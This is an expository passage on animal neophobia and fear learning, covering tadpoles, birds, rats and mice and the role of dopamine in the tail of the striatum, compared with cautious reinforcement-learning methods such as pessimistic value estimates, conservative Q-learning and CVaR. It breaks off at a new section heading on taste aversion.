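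Early exposure to signs of danger can also help an animal survive later. In *Embryonic background risk promotes the survival of tadpoles facing surface predators*, Crane, Chivers and Ferrari (2018) exposed frog eggs to alarm cues, then put each tadpole in a container with a predator two weeks after hatching. With spiders that ambush prey at the surface, the exposed tadpoles survived nearly twice as long as the others. With adult diving beetles, which spend about half their time in pursuit, the exposure made no difference. The exposed tadpoles probably survived longer with the spiders because they moved less and stayed near the bottom, although Crane and colleagues did not record this. If so, the embryos acquired a habit that works against one kind of predator.

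### When the food itself is new

In all the bird tests the food was familiar. A new food is a harder problem because an animal can't tell from a distance whether it is poisonous. Rats face this problem often because they eat almost anything, and they cannot vomit if they eat something poisonous. A wild rat typically takes a small amount of a new food and eats more over the following days only if it does not fall ill. This is why pest controllers prefer slow-acting poisons, which make the rat ill too late for it to connect the illness with the bait. The small first meal is a form of safe exploration, though it works only for poisons a rat can survive in small doses.

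Wild rats do not always avoid unfamiliar food. Dorfman and colleagues cite a field study that found no food neophobia in them, and suggest that the food was attractive enough to override the rats' fear.

Neophobia towards food usually passes within minutes, but some animals keep refusing a new food long after they stop fearing to approach and touch it. Biologists call this *dietary conservatism*. Some wild birds avoided a conspicuous, edible food for more than two years and 200 encounters, while others of the same species ate new foods readily. The trait is partly genetic, but experience changes it. A conservative bird accepts another novel food more readily if it has already met novel food in several colours, and it becomes even warier after a new food tastes bad. *Don't You Know That I'm Toxic?* cites the same lasting reluctance in blue tits.

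Szabo and Ringler tried to distinguish neophobia from conservatism in geckos by dusting ordinary crickets with black or white food colouring. Hesitating only at a new species of prey suggests neophobia, whereas a conservative gecko should also hesitate at an ordinary cricket in an unusual colour.

### Is anything ever completely new?

Researchers disagree about what neophobia is. One influential definition limits it to avoiding something solely because the animal has never experienced it or anything like it. Other definitions include any fear of new situations. Some researchers divide neophobia into fear of new foods, objects, places, predators and companions, but Dorfman and colleagues point out that these categories overlap. For example, a raven that avoids a scarecrow may be reacting to a strange object or to what looks like a person.

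Some researchers question the idea of novelty itself. They argue that nothing is ever wholly new to an animal, because it immediately compares anything it notices with what it already knows, just as people see moths and faces in an inkblot. In their view, an animal avoids an unfamiliar thing because it resembles something that hurt the animal before or something it was born fearing. How neophobic (fearful of unfamiliar things) an animal is therefore depends on its bad experiences, how much it generalises from them, its innate fears, and its experience of frightening things that proved harmless. The innate fears start out broad and shrink as the animal learns which are unnecessary, while bad experiences add new fears.

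This explains some findings well. Domesticated rats are less neophobic than wild rats even when both grow up in the same captive conditions. Neither group has had worse experiences than the other, so the difference is probably innate. This also explains the zebrafish findings, if the alarm cues taught the fish that strange smells in the water mean danger.

Even if an animal does compare every new object with everything it knows, novelty could still contribute to its fear. No object would be wholly new, but one very unlike anything familiar could be frightening for that reason alone. Dorfman and colleagues assume that an animal stays calm near an object that resembles nothing frightening. The objects in the ManyBirds study, bright assemblages without eyes, look like a fair test of this assumption, and a third of the birds did not touch the food beside them. One can reply that the objects resembled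 something the birds fear innately, but without an independent list of those fears, one could say the same of any object.

Szabo and Ringler cite studies of caracaras, mynas and capuchin monkeys in which juveniles were *less* neophobic than adults. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that innate fears start broad and shrink, which implies that inexperienced young animals should often be the most neophobic. The adults may have acquired more fears than they lost, but this would need evidence, especially for captive animals that have had few bad experiences. The Neophobia Threshold Hypothesis, in which young animals collect experience that neophobia later protects, predicts the age difference more directly.

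Evidence from brain lesions is also ambiguous. The meta-analysis *Patterns of predator neophobia* (Crane and Ferrari, 2017) found that lesions increased neophobia more than predation risk or social isolation did. This supports Dorfman and colleagues' call to study neophobia in the brain. But a lesion might increase neophobia by impairing an animal's memory of what is familiar, in which case novelty itself would be the cause.

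Dorfman and colleagues report no new data, but they make a testable prediction. Small nocturnal prey are in more danger under a full moon, but the moon does not change what an animal has learned or inherited. Dorfman and colleagues therefore expect an animal to be as wary of a new object on bright nights as on dark ones, provided it is equally hungry. One could also give zebrafish several equally unfamiliar odours that differ in how closely they resemble the alarm cue. If neophobia is generalised fear, the fish should fear the closest match most, whereas if novelty itself frightens them, they should fear all of the odours to some extent.

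Engineers can build either kind of caution into a learning agent. A safety critic, the network that predicts future harm, steers the agent away from situations that resemble past trouble, while the uncertainty penalty in SOOPER, the cautious planner that drove the race car, discourages it from entering unfamiliar ones.

### Low values for the unknown

An RL agent that learns values needs a starting estimate for each action it has never tried, and its designer can set that estimate high or low. Suppose the landing robot has tried only the east exit, which leads to a slow charger worth 2 points per trip, and has not tried the other three. One trip corrects an estimate, and when estimates tie, the robot takes the exits in the order shown. The table shows its estimates when unknown exits start at 20 and when they start at −5.

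| Exit | Actual reward | Start at 20 | After trip 1 | After trip 2 | Start at −5 | After trip 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East (slow charger) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| West (empty room) | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| North (dock) | 10 | 20 | 20 | 10 | −5 | −5 |
| South (stairwell) | −100 | 20 | 20 | 20 | −5 | −5 |
| Next choice | | west | north | south | east | east |

The optimistic robot finds the dock on its second trip. But its estimate of 20 for the stairwell is still higher than the 10 it earned at the dock, so it tries the stairwell on the third trip and is destroyed. The pessimistic robot survives and collects 200 points in 100 trips, when going to the dock every time would have earned 1,000. It never discovers its mistake, because an estimate that is too low keeps it from trying the exit, whereas one that is too high would lead it to try the exit and correct the estimate.

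Giving every unfamiliar exit the same low value also leaves the robot unable to tell which is safest. If the slow charger broke and the robot lost 10 points on every trip east, it would try another exit, much as a hungry animal overcomes its neophobia. If it chose randomly among the three tied exits, it would have a one-in-three chance of picking the stairwell. An animal that generalises from past falls might do better. An animal's neophobia also tends to fade while nothing bad happens, but the robot's estimate for the north exit will stay at −5 even if it passes that exit a hundred times.

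Pessimism is most useful in *offline* RL, in which an agent learns from a fixed record of earlier behaviour, such as driving logs, and cannot try anything itself. A neural network estimates a value for every action, including actions missing from the record, and some of these estimates will be far too high. An ordinary agent picks the action with the highest estimated value, so it tends to pick actions whose values are overestimated, and it cannot correct those estimates by experience.

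*Conservative Q-learning*, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, counters this during training by pushing down the values of actions the agent currently favours and pushing up the values of actions in the record. In a simplified case with a separate value for each action, the estimate settles at

Q = Q_data − α(μ/β − 1),

where Q_data is the estimate from the record alone, μ is how often the agent would choose the action, β is how often the action appears in the record, and α sets the strength of the pessimism. An action that the agent favours more than the record does loses value. If the action is missing from the record, nothing holds its value up, and it sinks until the agent hardly ever chooses it. The robot can therefore learn to avoid a stairwell without a single fall in its data.

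It can also learn to avoid the dock. Suppose 95% of the trips in the record go to the slow charger and 5% go to the dock. If α = 1 and the agent chooses higher-valued actions more often by the usual exponential rule, the values settle at about 2.4 for the slow charger and 2.2 for the dock. A robot that picks the higher value then goes to the slow charger, although every dock trip in the record earned 10. If dock trips are 20% of the record, the values are about 3.0 and 6.2, and the robot chooses the dock. The right amount of pessimism therefore depends on how well the record covers the good options, which the designer may not know.

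Animals can fail to recognize that something is safe even when they encounter evidence that it is. *Background level of risk determines how prey categorize predators and non-predators* describes damselfish from a high-risk background that failed to learn that an odour was harmless. The suggested reason is that wrongly trusting an odour does a fish more harm in a dangerous place.

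## How mice investigate an unfamiliar object

The usual test of neophobia measures only the delay before an animal eats, so it reveals little about what the animal does in the meantime. A mouse that finds a strange object in a familiar place approaches it, stays for a few seconds at most, retreats and comes back, often repeating this for more than ten minutes. Only some mice grow bolder. Researchers have studied both the mouse's posture and its brain cells during this behaviour, and two groups have proposed competing equations for it.

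### Approaching with the tail behind

For *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction* (2022), Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues filmed mice in a square arena with 60 cm sides. Each mouse first spent two 25-minute sessions in the empty arena. On the third day, the researchers taped an object, usually made of toy bricks, to the floor near one corner. Software tracked the mouse's nose, ears and tail base, and the researchers counted each visit within 7 cm of the object as a bout.

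The researchers then sorted the bouts by posture. In a *tail-behind* bout, the nose stays closer to the object than the tail throughout, so the mouse keeps facing the object. In a *tail-exposed* bout, the tail is closer than the nose at some point. All 26 mice with intact brains began with tail-behind bouts. Some started to expose their tails during the first day, while others never did. Differences between mice lasted into the second day, with the time a mouse spent near the object correlating strongly (0.87) across the two days. Time near the object on the first day had almost no relation to how long the mouse had spent in that corner before the object arrived, so the mice differed in how they reacted to the object rather than in how much they liked the corner.

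A second program, which splits video into recurring short movements without human labels, identified two movements typical of mice with a new object, a cautious approach and a cautious retreat. The retreat followed the approach about 71% of the time. Akiti and colleagues concluded that a mouse has already chosen how it will retreat when it starts its approach.

Nine other mice had spent half an hour a day with the object in their home cages before they found it in the arena. They also began with their tails behind them, but soon switched to tail-exposed bouts. An object in an unexpected place is therefore enough to make a mouse cautious at first, but the caution lasts longer if the object is also unfamiliar.

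### Removing dopamine from the tail of the striatum

Some dopamine cells signal reward prediction errors, while another group sends its fibres to the tail of the striatum, the rear part of a brain structure that helps to select actions. In *Dopamine neurons projecting to the posterior striatum reinforce avoidance of threatening stimuli*, Menegas, Akiti and colleagues (2018) compared these fibres with those in the ventral striatum, where dopamine follows reward.

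In the ventral striatum, activity rose with the size of a water reward and fell when the mouse received a puff of air in the face, a bitter taste or a smaller reward than it expected. In the tail of the striatum, activity rose in response to air puffs, loud tones and anything new, but rewards, bitter tastes and smaller rewards than expected had little effect. In *Double threat in striatal dopamine signaling*, Siciliano, Mills and Tye (2018) suggested that the tail responds to signs of imminent bodily harm. A rush of air may come from a predator, whereas a bitter drink gives the mouse a reason to change its behavior but not to flee immediately.

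The researchers then used a toxin to destroy the dopamine input to the tail of the striatum. *Multiple Dopamine Systems* (2019), by two of the researchers, Watabe-Uchida and Uchida, describes how these mice responded to a new object. Their first visits were as short as those of normal mice, but after a few minutes they stayed much longer at each visit. The number of visits did not change. If dopamine in the tail simply triggered retreat, the first visits should have been longer too. The result better fits a teaching signal that makes the mouse more careful next time.

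Other experiments support this interpretation. In a task with water on two sides, briefly stimulating the fibres while mice drank led them to choose the other side afterwards. Stimulating the fibres when mice were near a familiar object brought back the short bouts, which continued after the stimulation stopped. Mice without the dopamine input no longer learned to avoid a side that delivered air puffs, but still learned to avoid one that delivered bitter water or less water. The toxin is unlikely to have acted by removing glutamate, a second transmitter that some dopamine cells release. Siciliano and colleagues point out that mice whose dopamine cells could not release glutamate still retreated.

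### An initial guess about danger

Akiti and colleagues repeated the lesion in 17 mice and compared them with 17 sham-operated mice. All the lesioned mice still began with their tails behind them, but more of them than of the sham group went on to expose their tails. In another 15 mice, the researchers measured dopamine release in the tail of the striatum. Release rose as the mouse reached its closest point to the object and began to retreat, but not when it set out. Mice with larger dopamine responses spent less time near the object and took longer to expose their tails. However, once a mouse had started exposing its tail, the responses were about as large in bouts with the tail exposed as in bouts with the tail behind, so dopamine did not simply trigger each retreat.

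To explain this, the researchers adapted the learning rule that RL uses for reward. Let TP(t) be the *threat prediction* at step t of a visit, meaning the total threat the mouse expects from then on, with later threats counting for less. The *threat prediction error* is

δ = threat(t) + γTP(t+1) − TP(t),

and the mouse revises its prediction by

TP(t) ← TP(t) + ηδe(t),

where γ is the discount factor and η the learning rate. The last term, e(t), is a fading record of the steps the mouse has just passed through, so that one error can also correct earlier predictions.

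The rule needs an initial threat prediction. If the object did real harm on every visit, the prediction would only rise, and every mouse would end up avoiding it. If all predictions started at zero and nothing happened, no mouse would ever become afraid. Akiti and colleagues therefore make the initial prediction positive. They call it a *shaping bonus*, after a technique in RL that guides early learning without changing what the agent eventually learns. In their view, its size depends on how physically striking the object is, and dopamine in the tail of the striatum signals it.

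A simplified version has two places, the object and a spot just in front of it where the mouse decides whether to go on. Nothing bad ever happens, so on each visit the prediction at the object moves a tenth of the way towards zero. The prediction at the spot in front moves a tenth of the way towards the prediction at the object.

| Visits so far | Prediction at the object | Prediction just in front |
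|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 1.31 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The mouse's fear in front of the object grows at first, although every visit is harmless, because the mouse is learning to anticipate the danger it initially guessed was there. If it turns back whenever the prediction in front exceeds 0.5, it stops after four visits. The predictions then stay at 1.31 at the object and 0.58 in front of it, so this neophobic mouse never finds out that the object is safe. The same rule produces a bold mouse if the initial guess is 1. This mouse has half the fear throughout, and its prediction in front peaks at 0.39, so it keeps visiting and its fear fades.

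The full model also includes the prediction's uncertainty, measured as a variance of 1 on the first visit, 1/2 on the second and 1/3 on the third. The mouse keeps its tail behind its body while it cannot tell whether the threat is above or below its threshold, and exposes its tail once it is fairly sure that the threat is below. This explains the behavior of the mice that met a familiar object in an unexpected place, since they were uncertain at first but had already unlearned the initial guess.

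On this account, mice fear strong stimuli whose consequences they do not yet know, rather than novelty itself. A dull new object should therefore cause much less avoidance than a striking one. The landing robot that gave every unknown exit a value of −5 could not distinguish between its exits in this way.

The evidence for the equations is weaker than that for the role of dopamine. Akiti and colleagues chose the learning settings without fitting them to individual mice. Their simulated mouse kept visiting the object even when its threat prediction was above the threshold, so they inferred permanent avoidance from the curves. They also showed that a different model, in which the tail of the striatum predicts how surprising the object will be, produces a similar range of behaviour.

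It is also unclear which signal reduces the threat prediction as the fear fades. In the equations, fear declines through negative errors, when less threat arrives than the mouse expected. Yet Watabe-Uchida and Uchida report that dopamine in the tail of the striatum did not dip when an expected air puff failed to arrive, unlike dopamine in the ventral striatum, which dips when an expected reward fails to arrive. They consider this useful because an animal that has learned of a danger should not forget it too quickly.

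### A monster between the mouse and its water

In these experiments the mouse could gain only information from the object. Tsutsui-Kimura, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine in the tail of the striatum facilitates avoidance in threat–reward conflicts*, gave mice a stronger reason to approach. A door opened and a thirsty mouse left its shelter to get water in an arena. An object the researchers called a monster stood at the far end. When the mouse crossed an invisible line, the monster charged back and forth with a loud noise until the mouse returned to its shelter, but it never hurt the mouse.

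On the first trial all 24 mice crossed the line, and most then fled without drinking. Over the first day they turned back before the line more and more often. A motionless monster had little effect on mice that had never seen one move, but it kept mice away once they had seen it charge. Over the following days the mice reached the water more often, mainly because fewer of them fled once the monster moved. Even on trials when they drank, they returned to the shelter faster than they did without a monster. They seem to have learned to act despite the threat while still expecting it.

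Dopamine in the tail of the striatum surged when the monster charged but did not respond to water. A big monster produced a larger surge than a small one and kept more mice from the water. Among 19 mice, those with larger surges avoided the monster more often (correlation 0.69).

The researchers also distinguished two kinds of neurons that receive the dopamine, D1 and D2, named after their dopamine receptors. Both kinds became active when the monster appeared. Strong D1 activity accompanied avoidance, and strong D2 activity accompanied reaching the water.

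| Change in the tail of the striatum | Effect on the first day | Effect on later days |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of dopamine input | mice reach the water from the first trial | avoidance stays low |
| Loss of D1 neurons | less avoidance | avoidance stays low |
| Loss of D2 neurons | normal avoidance | avoidance does not decline |
| Drug that raises dopamine | more avoidance of a small monster | mice take longer to overcome a big one |

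The mice without dopamine input had noticed the monster, since they also hurried home, but they did not tend to give up the water. The D2 neuron result may help with the puzzle about fading fear. If one group of cells keeps the threat estimate while another lets the mouse override it, a mouse can become bold without forgetting the threat.

In the 2018 experiments, the lesion spared the mouse's first reactions, which suggested that dopamine only drives learning. But Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues found that the lesion changed behaviour on the first trial. They suggest the results differ because an air puff strikes the eye directly, whereas the mouse must estimate how dangerous a charging object might be, even on first sight. They also activated the dopamine fibres while mice saw and heard a strong new stimulus, which strengthened the response of D1 neurons at once and kept it strong the next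 day. Dopamine in the tail therefore appears to affect the current decision as well as later ones.

### Newer evidence on the same circuit

Later work extends the idea beyond strange objects. Zafiri, Salinas-Hernández and colleagues (2024) reported that dopamine cells projecting to the tail of the striatum signal an aversive prediction error when an animal learns that a cue predicts danger. The animal needs these cells specifically while it acquires the fear. *Corticonigral projections recruit substantia nigra pars lateralis dopaminergic neurons for auditory threat* describes the central amygdala, a region involved in fear, as the main regulator of these cells, acting by silencing the inhibitory cells around them. It also describes a route from the cortex to these cells that contributes to memories of threatening sounds.

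*Inhibitory Pedunculopontine Neurons Gate Dopamine-Mediated Motor Actions of Unsigned Valence* provides a check that does not rely on a toxin. Researchers used light to activate brainstem cells that reduce dopamine release in the rear of the striatum whenever a mouse came within 5 cm of a new object and faced it. The mice retreated less but made about as many visits as before. This is modest support, because the test group had nine mice and the control group only three.

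Green, Iyer and colleagues (2026) also used the monster task in *Dopamine in the ventral and tail of striatum supports global and local*. They found that destroying the dopamine input to the *ventral* striatum reduced threat avoidance, much as losing dopamine in the tail did, which makes the division between a reward system and a threat system less clear-cut. Ventral dopamine tracked how fast the mouse was moving towards its current goal, whether water or shelter, while dopamine in the tail tracked how close the monster was and whether the mouse was facing it. It makes sense that avoidance needs both, because a fleeing mouse is also heading for somewhere safe.

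### Brave, intermediate and timid mice

In *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, Shen and Dayan (2025) reanalyzed data from the 26 mice that had encountered an unfamiliar object. They classified tail-behind bouts as cautious and tail-exposed bouts as confident, then grouped the mice by how their visits changed over 100 minutes.

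| Group | Mice | Usual course |
|---|---|---|
| Brave | 12 | cautious visits, then frequent confident ones, then fewer |
| Intermediate | 5 | cautious visits, then confident ones at a steady rate |
| Timid | 9 | cautious visits throughout, usually less frequent later |

The model is a simple game in which the mouse can leave its nest to visit the object, either cautiously or confidently, and stay for two, three or four steps. The mouse imagines that a predator may be watching. A confident visit yields more information per step, but a cautious one gives the mouse a better chance of escape if a predator detects it. The arena had no predator, so every visit ended safely.

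The modeled mouse is a *Bayes-adaptive* planner, which treats its own beliefs as part of its situation. Like the Bayesian agent with the two buttons, it considers both where an action will take it and what it will know afterwards. A short visit to the object can be worthwhile because a safe return would justify longer visits later.

### A hazard that rises with each step

The mouse assumes that the longer it stays, the more likely the predator is to detect it. The hazard at step τ is

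h_τ = h_(τ−1) + (1 − h_(τ−1))θ_τ,

where θ_τ is the fraction of the remaining distance to certainty that the hazard climbs at that step. The first step carries no risk. If each θ after that is 0.25, the hazard is 25% at the second step, 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 44% at the third and 58% at the fourth. It goes back to the start when the mouse returns to its nest. This is why the model mouse visits in short bouts, leaving before the hazard gets too high and waiting until the imagined predator has lost interest.

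The mouse does not know the θs, so it has a prior for each, which is a *Beta distribution*. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior works like a memory of *a* detections and *b* safe outcomes, so its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each safe outcome adds 1 to *b*. Two mice can therefore expect the same danger but revise their estimates at very different rates. For example, Beta(0.5, 1.5) and Beta(10, 30) both have a mean of 0.25. After ten safe visits of two steps, the first becomes Beta(0.5, 11.5), with a mean of about 0.04, and the second becomes Beta(10, 40), with a mean of 0.20. The second mouse would need 200 safe visits to reach the mean that the first reaches after ten.

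Each hazard in the formula depends on the one before it, so short visits also reduce the expected danger of longer ones. The table shows this for the two mice, assuming that all their θs start with a mean of 0.25.

| Length of stay | Hazard before any visit | Flexible mouse after ten two-step visits | Stubborn mouse after ten two-step visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 25% | 4% | 20% |
| 3 steps | 44% | 28% | 40% |
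| 4 steps | 58% | 46% | 55% |

The flexible mouse can now try three steps at about the risk it first accepted for two, and it can keep adding steps this way. Similarly, SOOPER, the cautious planner that drove the race car, allows bolder actions as its uncertainty shrinks. In the fitted models, brave mice had flexible priors and expected the hazard to rise slowly, while timid mice had inflexible priors and expected it to rise steeply. The hazard they expected at the second step differed much less, averaging 22% for brave mice and 28% for timid ones.

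### Curiosity that runs down

Something must also draw the mouse to the object. The model gives it a pool of exploration bonus, G, a simple stand-in for the value of finding out whether the object is useful (the same idea as a novelty bonus in RL). At each step at the object, the mouse collects a fraction ω of the pool, and an amount f flows back as its knowledge goes out of date:

G ← min{(1 − ω)G + f, G₀}.

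Confident visits drain the pool slightly faster than cautious ones. The pool only refills while the mouse is away from the object, and it never exceeds its starting size, G₀.

Suppose the pool starts at 10, ω is 0.1 and f is 0.1. The first step at the object earns a bonus of 1. After 20 steps there, the pool has fallen to about 2.1, and a further step earns only 0.21. This explains why even brave mice eventually visit less often, since they have learned that the object is safe but not very interesting.

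### Weighing the worst outcomes

The last part of the model is the quantity the mouse tries to maximise. An ordinary RL agent maximises the average over all outcomes, while an agent that uses *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) maximises the average over only the worst fraction α of them. The two are the same when α = 1, and a smaller α gives more weight to the worst outcomes.

Suppose a visit has ten equally likely outcomes, nine worth +3 and one worth −20, and staying in the nest is worth 0. The average is (27 − 20)/10 = 0.7, so a mouse that maximises the average makes the visit. A mouse with α = 0.2 considers only the worst two outcomes, −20 and one of the +3s. Their average is −8.5, so it stays in the nest. In this example, any mouse with α below about 0.77 would also stay.

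Shen and Dayan used *nested* CVaR, which applies this weighting at each step instead of once to the total. The value of being in state s becomes

V(s) = max over actions of [r(s) + γ × min over ξ of Σ ξ(s′)T(s, s′)V(s′)],

where T(s, s′) is the mouse's current estimate of the probability of moving to state s′ under the action it is considering. The mouse chooses the best action, after first multiplying the probabilities by the weights ξ that make the action look worst. No weight may exceed 1/α, and the adjusted probabilities must still add up to 1. With α = 0.2, for instance, the mouse can treat a bad outcome as up to five times as likely as it believes it to be. The nested version also keeps the mouse's plans consistent, whereas an agent that applies a fixed CVaR afresh to the total return may depart from its own plan partway through.

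### Why timid mice are never reassured

A timid mouse's expectation of danger and its curiosity both fall with each visit, but curiosity falls faster. In the examples above, ten two-step visits cut the bonus by about four-fifths, but they cut the stubborn mouse's hazard at the second step by only a fifth, and at the fourth step by even less. The danger still outweighs the reward of a longer stay, so the mouse keeps its visits short and starts to make fewer of them. It will not make the longer visits that would give it direct evidence about the later steps. Shen and Dayan call this *self-censoring*. For the flexible mouse, the hazard at the second step fell by five-sixths, slightly more than the bonus, so this mouse could move on to longer visits in time.

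The timid mouse still makes occasional short visits, because its pool refills while it stays in the nest. Each time it returns safely, it becomes slightly less afraid. The model therefore implies that every mouse will eventually approach with confidence, though the most pessimistic ones may take a very long time. The experiment ended too soon to check this.

### Pessimism and risk aversion look the same

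In this model, a mouse may be timid because it expects much danger, or because it expects little but puts great weight on the worst outcomes. In the example with ten outcomes, the mouse with α = 0.2 believed that disaster had a 10% probability and valued the visit at −8.5. A mouse that maximises the average would value the visit the same if it believed that disaster had a 50% probability, since 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−20) = −8.5. Both mice stay at home, so an observer cannot tell from that behaviour why either is timid.

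Shen and Dayan found that, for a typical mouse, a low α with an optimistic prior fitted the data about as well as a higher α with a pessimistic one. When they set α to 1 (no risk aversion) for every mouse and varied only the priors, the model still matched the full range of behaviour. When they gave every mouse the same prior and varied only α, the model did not match it, because α cannot change how steeply the hazard rises from one step to the next. The data therefore support differences in prior beliefs, but do not show that mice differ in risk aversion, or even that they are risk-averse.

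The mice that met a familiar object give another reason to doubt that α is a lasting trait. Their fitted values of α were higher than those of the brave mice that met a new object, yet living with an object for a few days should change a mouse's beliefs about it, not its temperament. The fits also call for caution because the model has nine adjustable settings per mouse, six of them for the hazard prior, and the researchers fitted these to only four or five numbers summarising each mouse's behaviour.

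Pessimism and risk aversion should lead to different behavior once a mouse has nothing left to learn. Suppose researchers repeatedly forced a mouse to take a gamble with a true 10% chance of a bad but survivable outcome. A pessimistic mouse would learn the true probability and start taking the gamble when given the choice, whereas a risk-averse mouse would keep refusing it. Shen and Dayan make the general point that risk aversion persists after learning ends, and they expect forced exposure to speed up the correction of a false prior. Knowing which cause applies would be useful because more experience can correct pessimism but not risk aversion.

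### What the two models dispute

Both models describe the same mice, and in both, avoiding the object can keep a mouse from learning that it is safe. They differ on what happens inside a mouse that first investigates the object and then avoids it.

| | Akiti and colleagues | Shen and Dayan |
|---|---|---|
| How the mouse decides | stored threat predictions, which errors correct | planning ahead with a model of the danger |
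| Expected danger before avoidance sets in | rises near the object | falls throughout |
| Why the mouse avoids the object | the threat prediction crosses a threshold | curiosity falls faster than fear |
| Main source of individual differences | the initial guess about the threat | priors, curiosity and possibly risk aversion |
| Long-term prospect for timid mice | they may stay trapped in avoidance | they keep returning and slowly gain confidence |

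Shen and Dayan can explain more of the behaviour, such as why timid mice keep coming back and why brave mice lengthen their visits when they become confident. But their model has more parameters and its own errors. For example, its simulated visits can only get longer, while some real mice shortened theirs towards the end. The dopamine experiments favour the simpler model in one respect, because it specifies what the tail of the striatum does. In Shen and Dayan's planning model, dopamine there might set the hazard prior or how bad an attack is assumed to be, but nobody has tested this.

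The monster task provides some indirect evidence. On the first day, thirsty mice turned back earlier and earlier even though the water remained just as useful. A loss of curiosity cannot explain this, so their expectation of threat must have risen. However, the monster charged at them, whereas the toy bricks did nothing.

A more direct test would be to put water beside the bricks once a timid mouse had largely stopped visiting them. If the mouse had come to expect more danger, attracting it should take more water than on the first day. If it had only lost its curiosity, less water should be enough.

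Both models could also be right, each about a different stage. Planning over beliefs takes a lot of computation, and an animal could do it once and store the result as a habit. Shen and Dayan suggest that much of this planning may be unnecessary because animals have already evolved fast reactions that look carefully planned.

### CVaR in artificial agents

In RL, CVaR can tighten a limit on average cost by applying it to only the worst episodes. If the average cost over all episodes is limited to 25, the robot whose falls cost 1,000 each can fall in at most one episode out of 40. If the average over the worst 5% of episodes is limited to 25, it can fall in at most one out of 800.

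CVaR is also closely connected to pessimistic planning. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) showed that optimising CVaR is equivalent to optimising the average under the worst model errors that a fixed budget allows. Nested CVaR does something similar at each step by shifting probability towards bad outcomes. Risk aversion in mice can therefore look like pessimism, and an engineer can often get similar caution from either one.

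Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, combined CVaR with Bayes-adaptive planning in artificial agents before anyone fitted the combination to mice. They showed that such an agent guards against both its ignorance of the environment and the chance events within it. A pessimistic prior guards only against ignorance. In the mouse model, for example, a prior about detection does not affect the chance that an escape fails once the predator has noticed the mouse, whereas CVaR gives more weight to both detection and a failed escape.

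Using CVaR has two practical drawbacks. The agent has to estimate the whole distribution of outcomes, or at least its bad end, rather than just the average. It also learns from less data, because if only the worst 5% of episodes count, it ignores the other 95%. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022) proved that under certain conditions this leaves an agent stuck with a poor policy, because it disregards the episodes in which it happened to find a better one. Their remedy is to start with little risk aversion and increase it during training, while deliberately sampling more of the difficult conditions. The agent's problem resembles the timid mouse's, except that the agent discards encouraging evidence that the mouse never collects.

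Bayes-adaptive planning also takes a lot of computation, because each possible observation leads to a different set of beliefs that the agent must plan for. Shen and Dayan looked only five steps ahead in a game with a handful of states, and even then they replaced the full calculation of curiosity with the simple pool. A robot in a real building would need much rougher approximations.

CVaR can give extra weight only to outcomes to which the agent already assigns some probability. If the landing robot has never encountered a stairwell and its prior includes nothing like a fall, the worst 5% of its predicted outcomes are trips to empty rooms, and it will drive through the south exit however small α is. The mouse in the model is careful from its first visit because its prior includes a hidden predator, although it has never seen one near the object.

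## How animals learn what to fear, and how fear limits choice

An animal cannot inherit a warning about every danger it will meet. A mouse has no inborn fear of a particular tone, but if the tone ends in a shock a few times, the mouse freezes when it hears the tone again. Psychologists call this *fear conditioning*. In a typical recent experiment, Kutlu, Cajigas Gabriel and colleagues (2025) played mice a five-second tone followed at once by a half-second shock to the feet, eleven times in a session (*Novelty Influences Dopamine Responses to Conditioned and Unconditioned Aversive Stimuli*). They measured fear as the share of the tone's duration that a mouse spent motionless except for breathing.

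The mouse cannot control the shock. It learns that the tone predicts it, and freezes in response. Freezing is a *Pavlovian response* because the reaction to the prediction is built in. In *instrumental learning*, an animal learns which of its own actions lead to better outcomes. Wild animals learn in both ways at once, and sometimes the built-in reaction is the wrong action.

### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

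In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for Pavlovian learning that researchers still use. *Dopamine*, which applies the rule to the treatment of fear, gives it as

ΔV = α(λ − ΣV).

V is the strength of the association between a cue and the shock, and ΔV is the change in V after one trial. λ is the maximum strength the shock can support (zero if no shock comes), and ΣV is the total prediction from all the cues present. The learning rate α sets how far one trial moves V. The landing robot corrects its estimates in the same way, except that it predicts reward instead of shock and also considers later steps.

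Suppose λ is 1, α is 0.3 and the tone is the only cue. V is 0.30 after the first shock, and 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76 after the next three. The mouse learns less from each shock because it is less surprised.

The sum matters when several cues occur together. If a light already fully predicts the shock and researchers add a tone, the prediction error is 1 − 1 = 0, so the mouse learns nothing about the tone. Psychologists call this *blocking*, and it keeps an animal from fearing everything that was nearby when it got hurt. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* counts blocking among the findings that the rule explains well.

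In mammals, fear learning depends on the amygdala. According to *A role for midline and intralaminar thalamus in the associative blocking*, the basolateral part is critical for learning a fear, and the central part for both learning and showing it. Cells in the basolateral part receive information about a cue and the shock it predicts, and form the memory. These cells influence the central part, which controls the fear reaction through its output to the brainstem. An animal with damage to the basolateral part can still feel a shock but is poor at learning what predicts it.

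### Learning from a single event

At a learning rate of 0.3, the mouse needs four shocks to get three-quarters of the way to full fear. That is too slow for dangers that few animals survive twice, and real animals can learn much faster. *Another Example of Conditioned Taste Aversion*, a review that compares snails with mammals, lists learning in a single trial as a main feature of *taste aversion*, the avoidance of a flavour that came before sickness.

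A higher learning rate explains only part of this. With α at 0.8, one shock raises V to 0.80, but one harmless tone then lowers it to 0.16. Taste aversions do not fade that quickly, so reproducing them requires a much lower learning rate for harmless trials than for harmful ones.

Fast learning also leads to mistakes, because an animal cannot tell a cause from a coincidence after one event. *Classical Conditioning* retells a story from the psychologist Martin Seligman, who ate filet mignon with béarnaise sauce and became ill that night. He turned out to have flu, but he continued to dislike the sauce even though he knew it hadn't made him ill.

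### Sickness goes with taste, pain with sights and sounds

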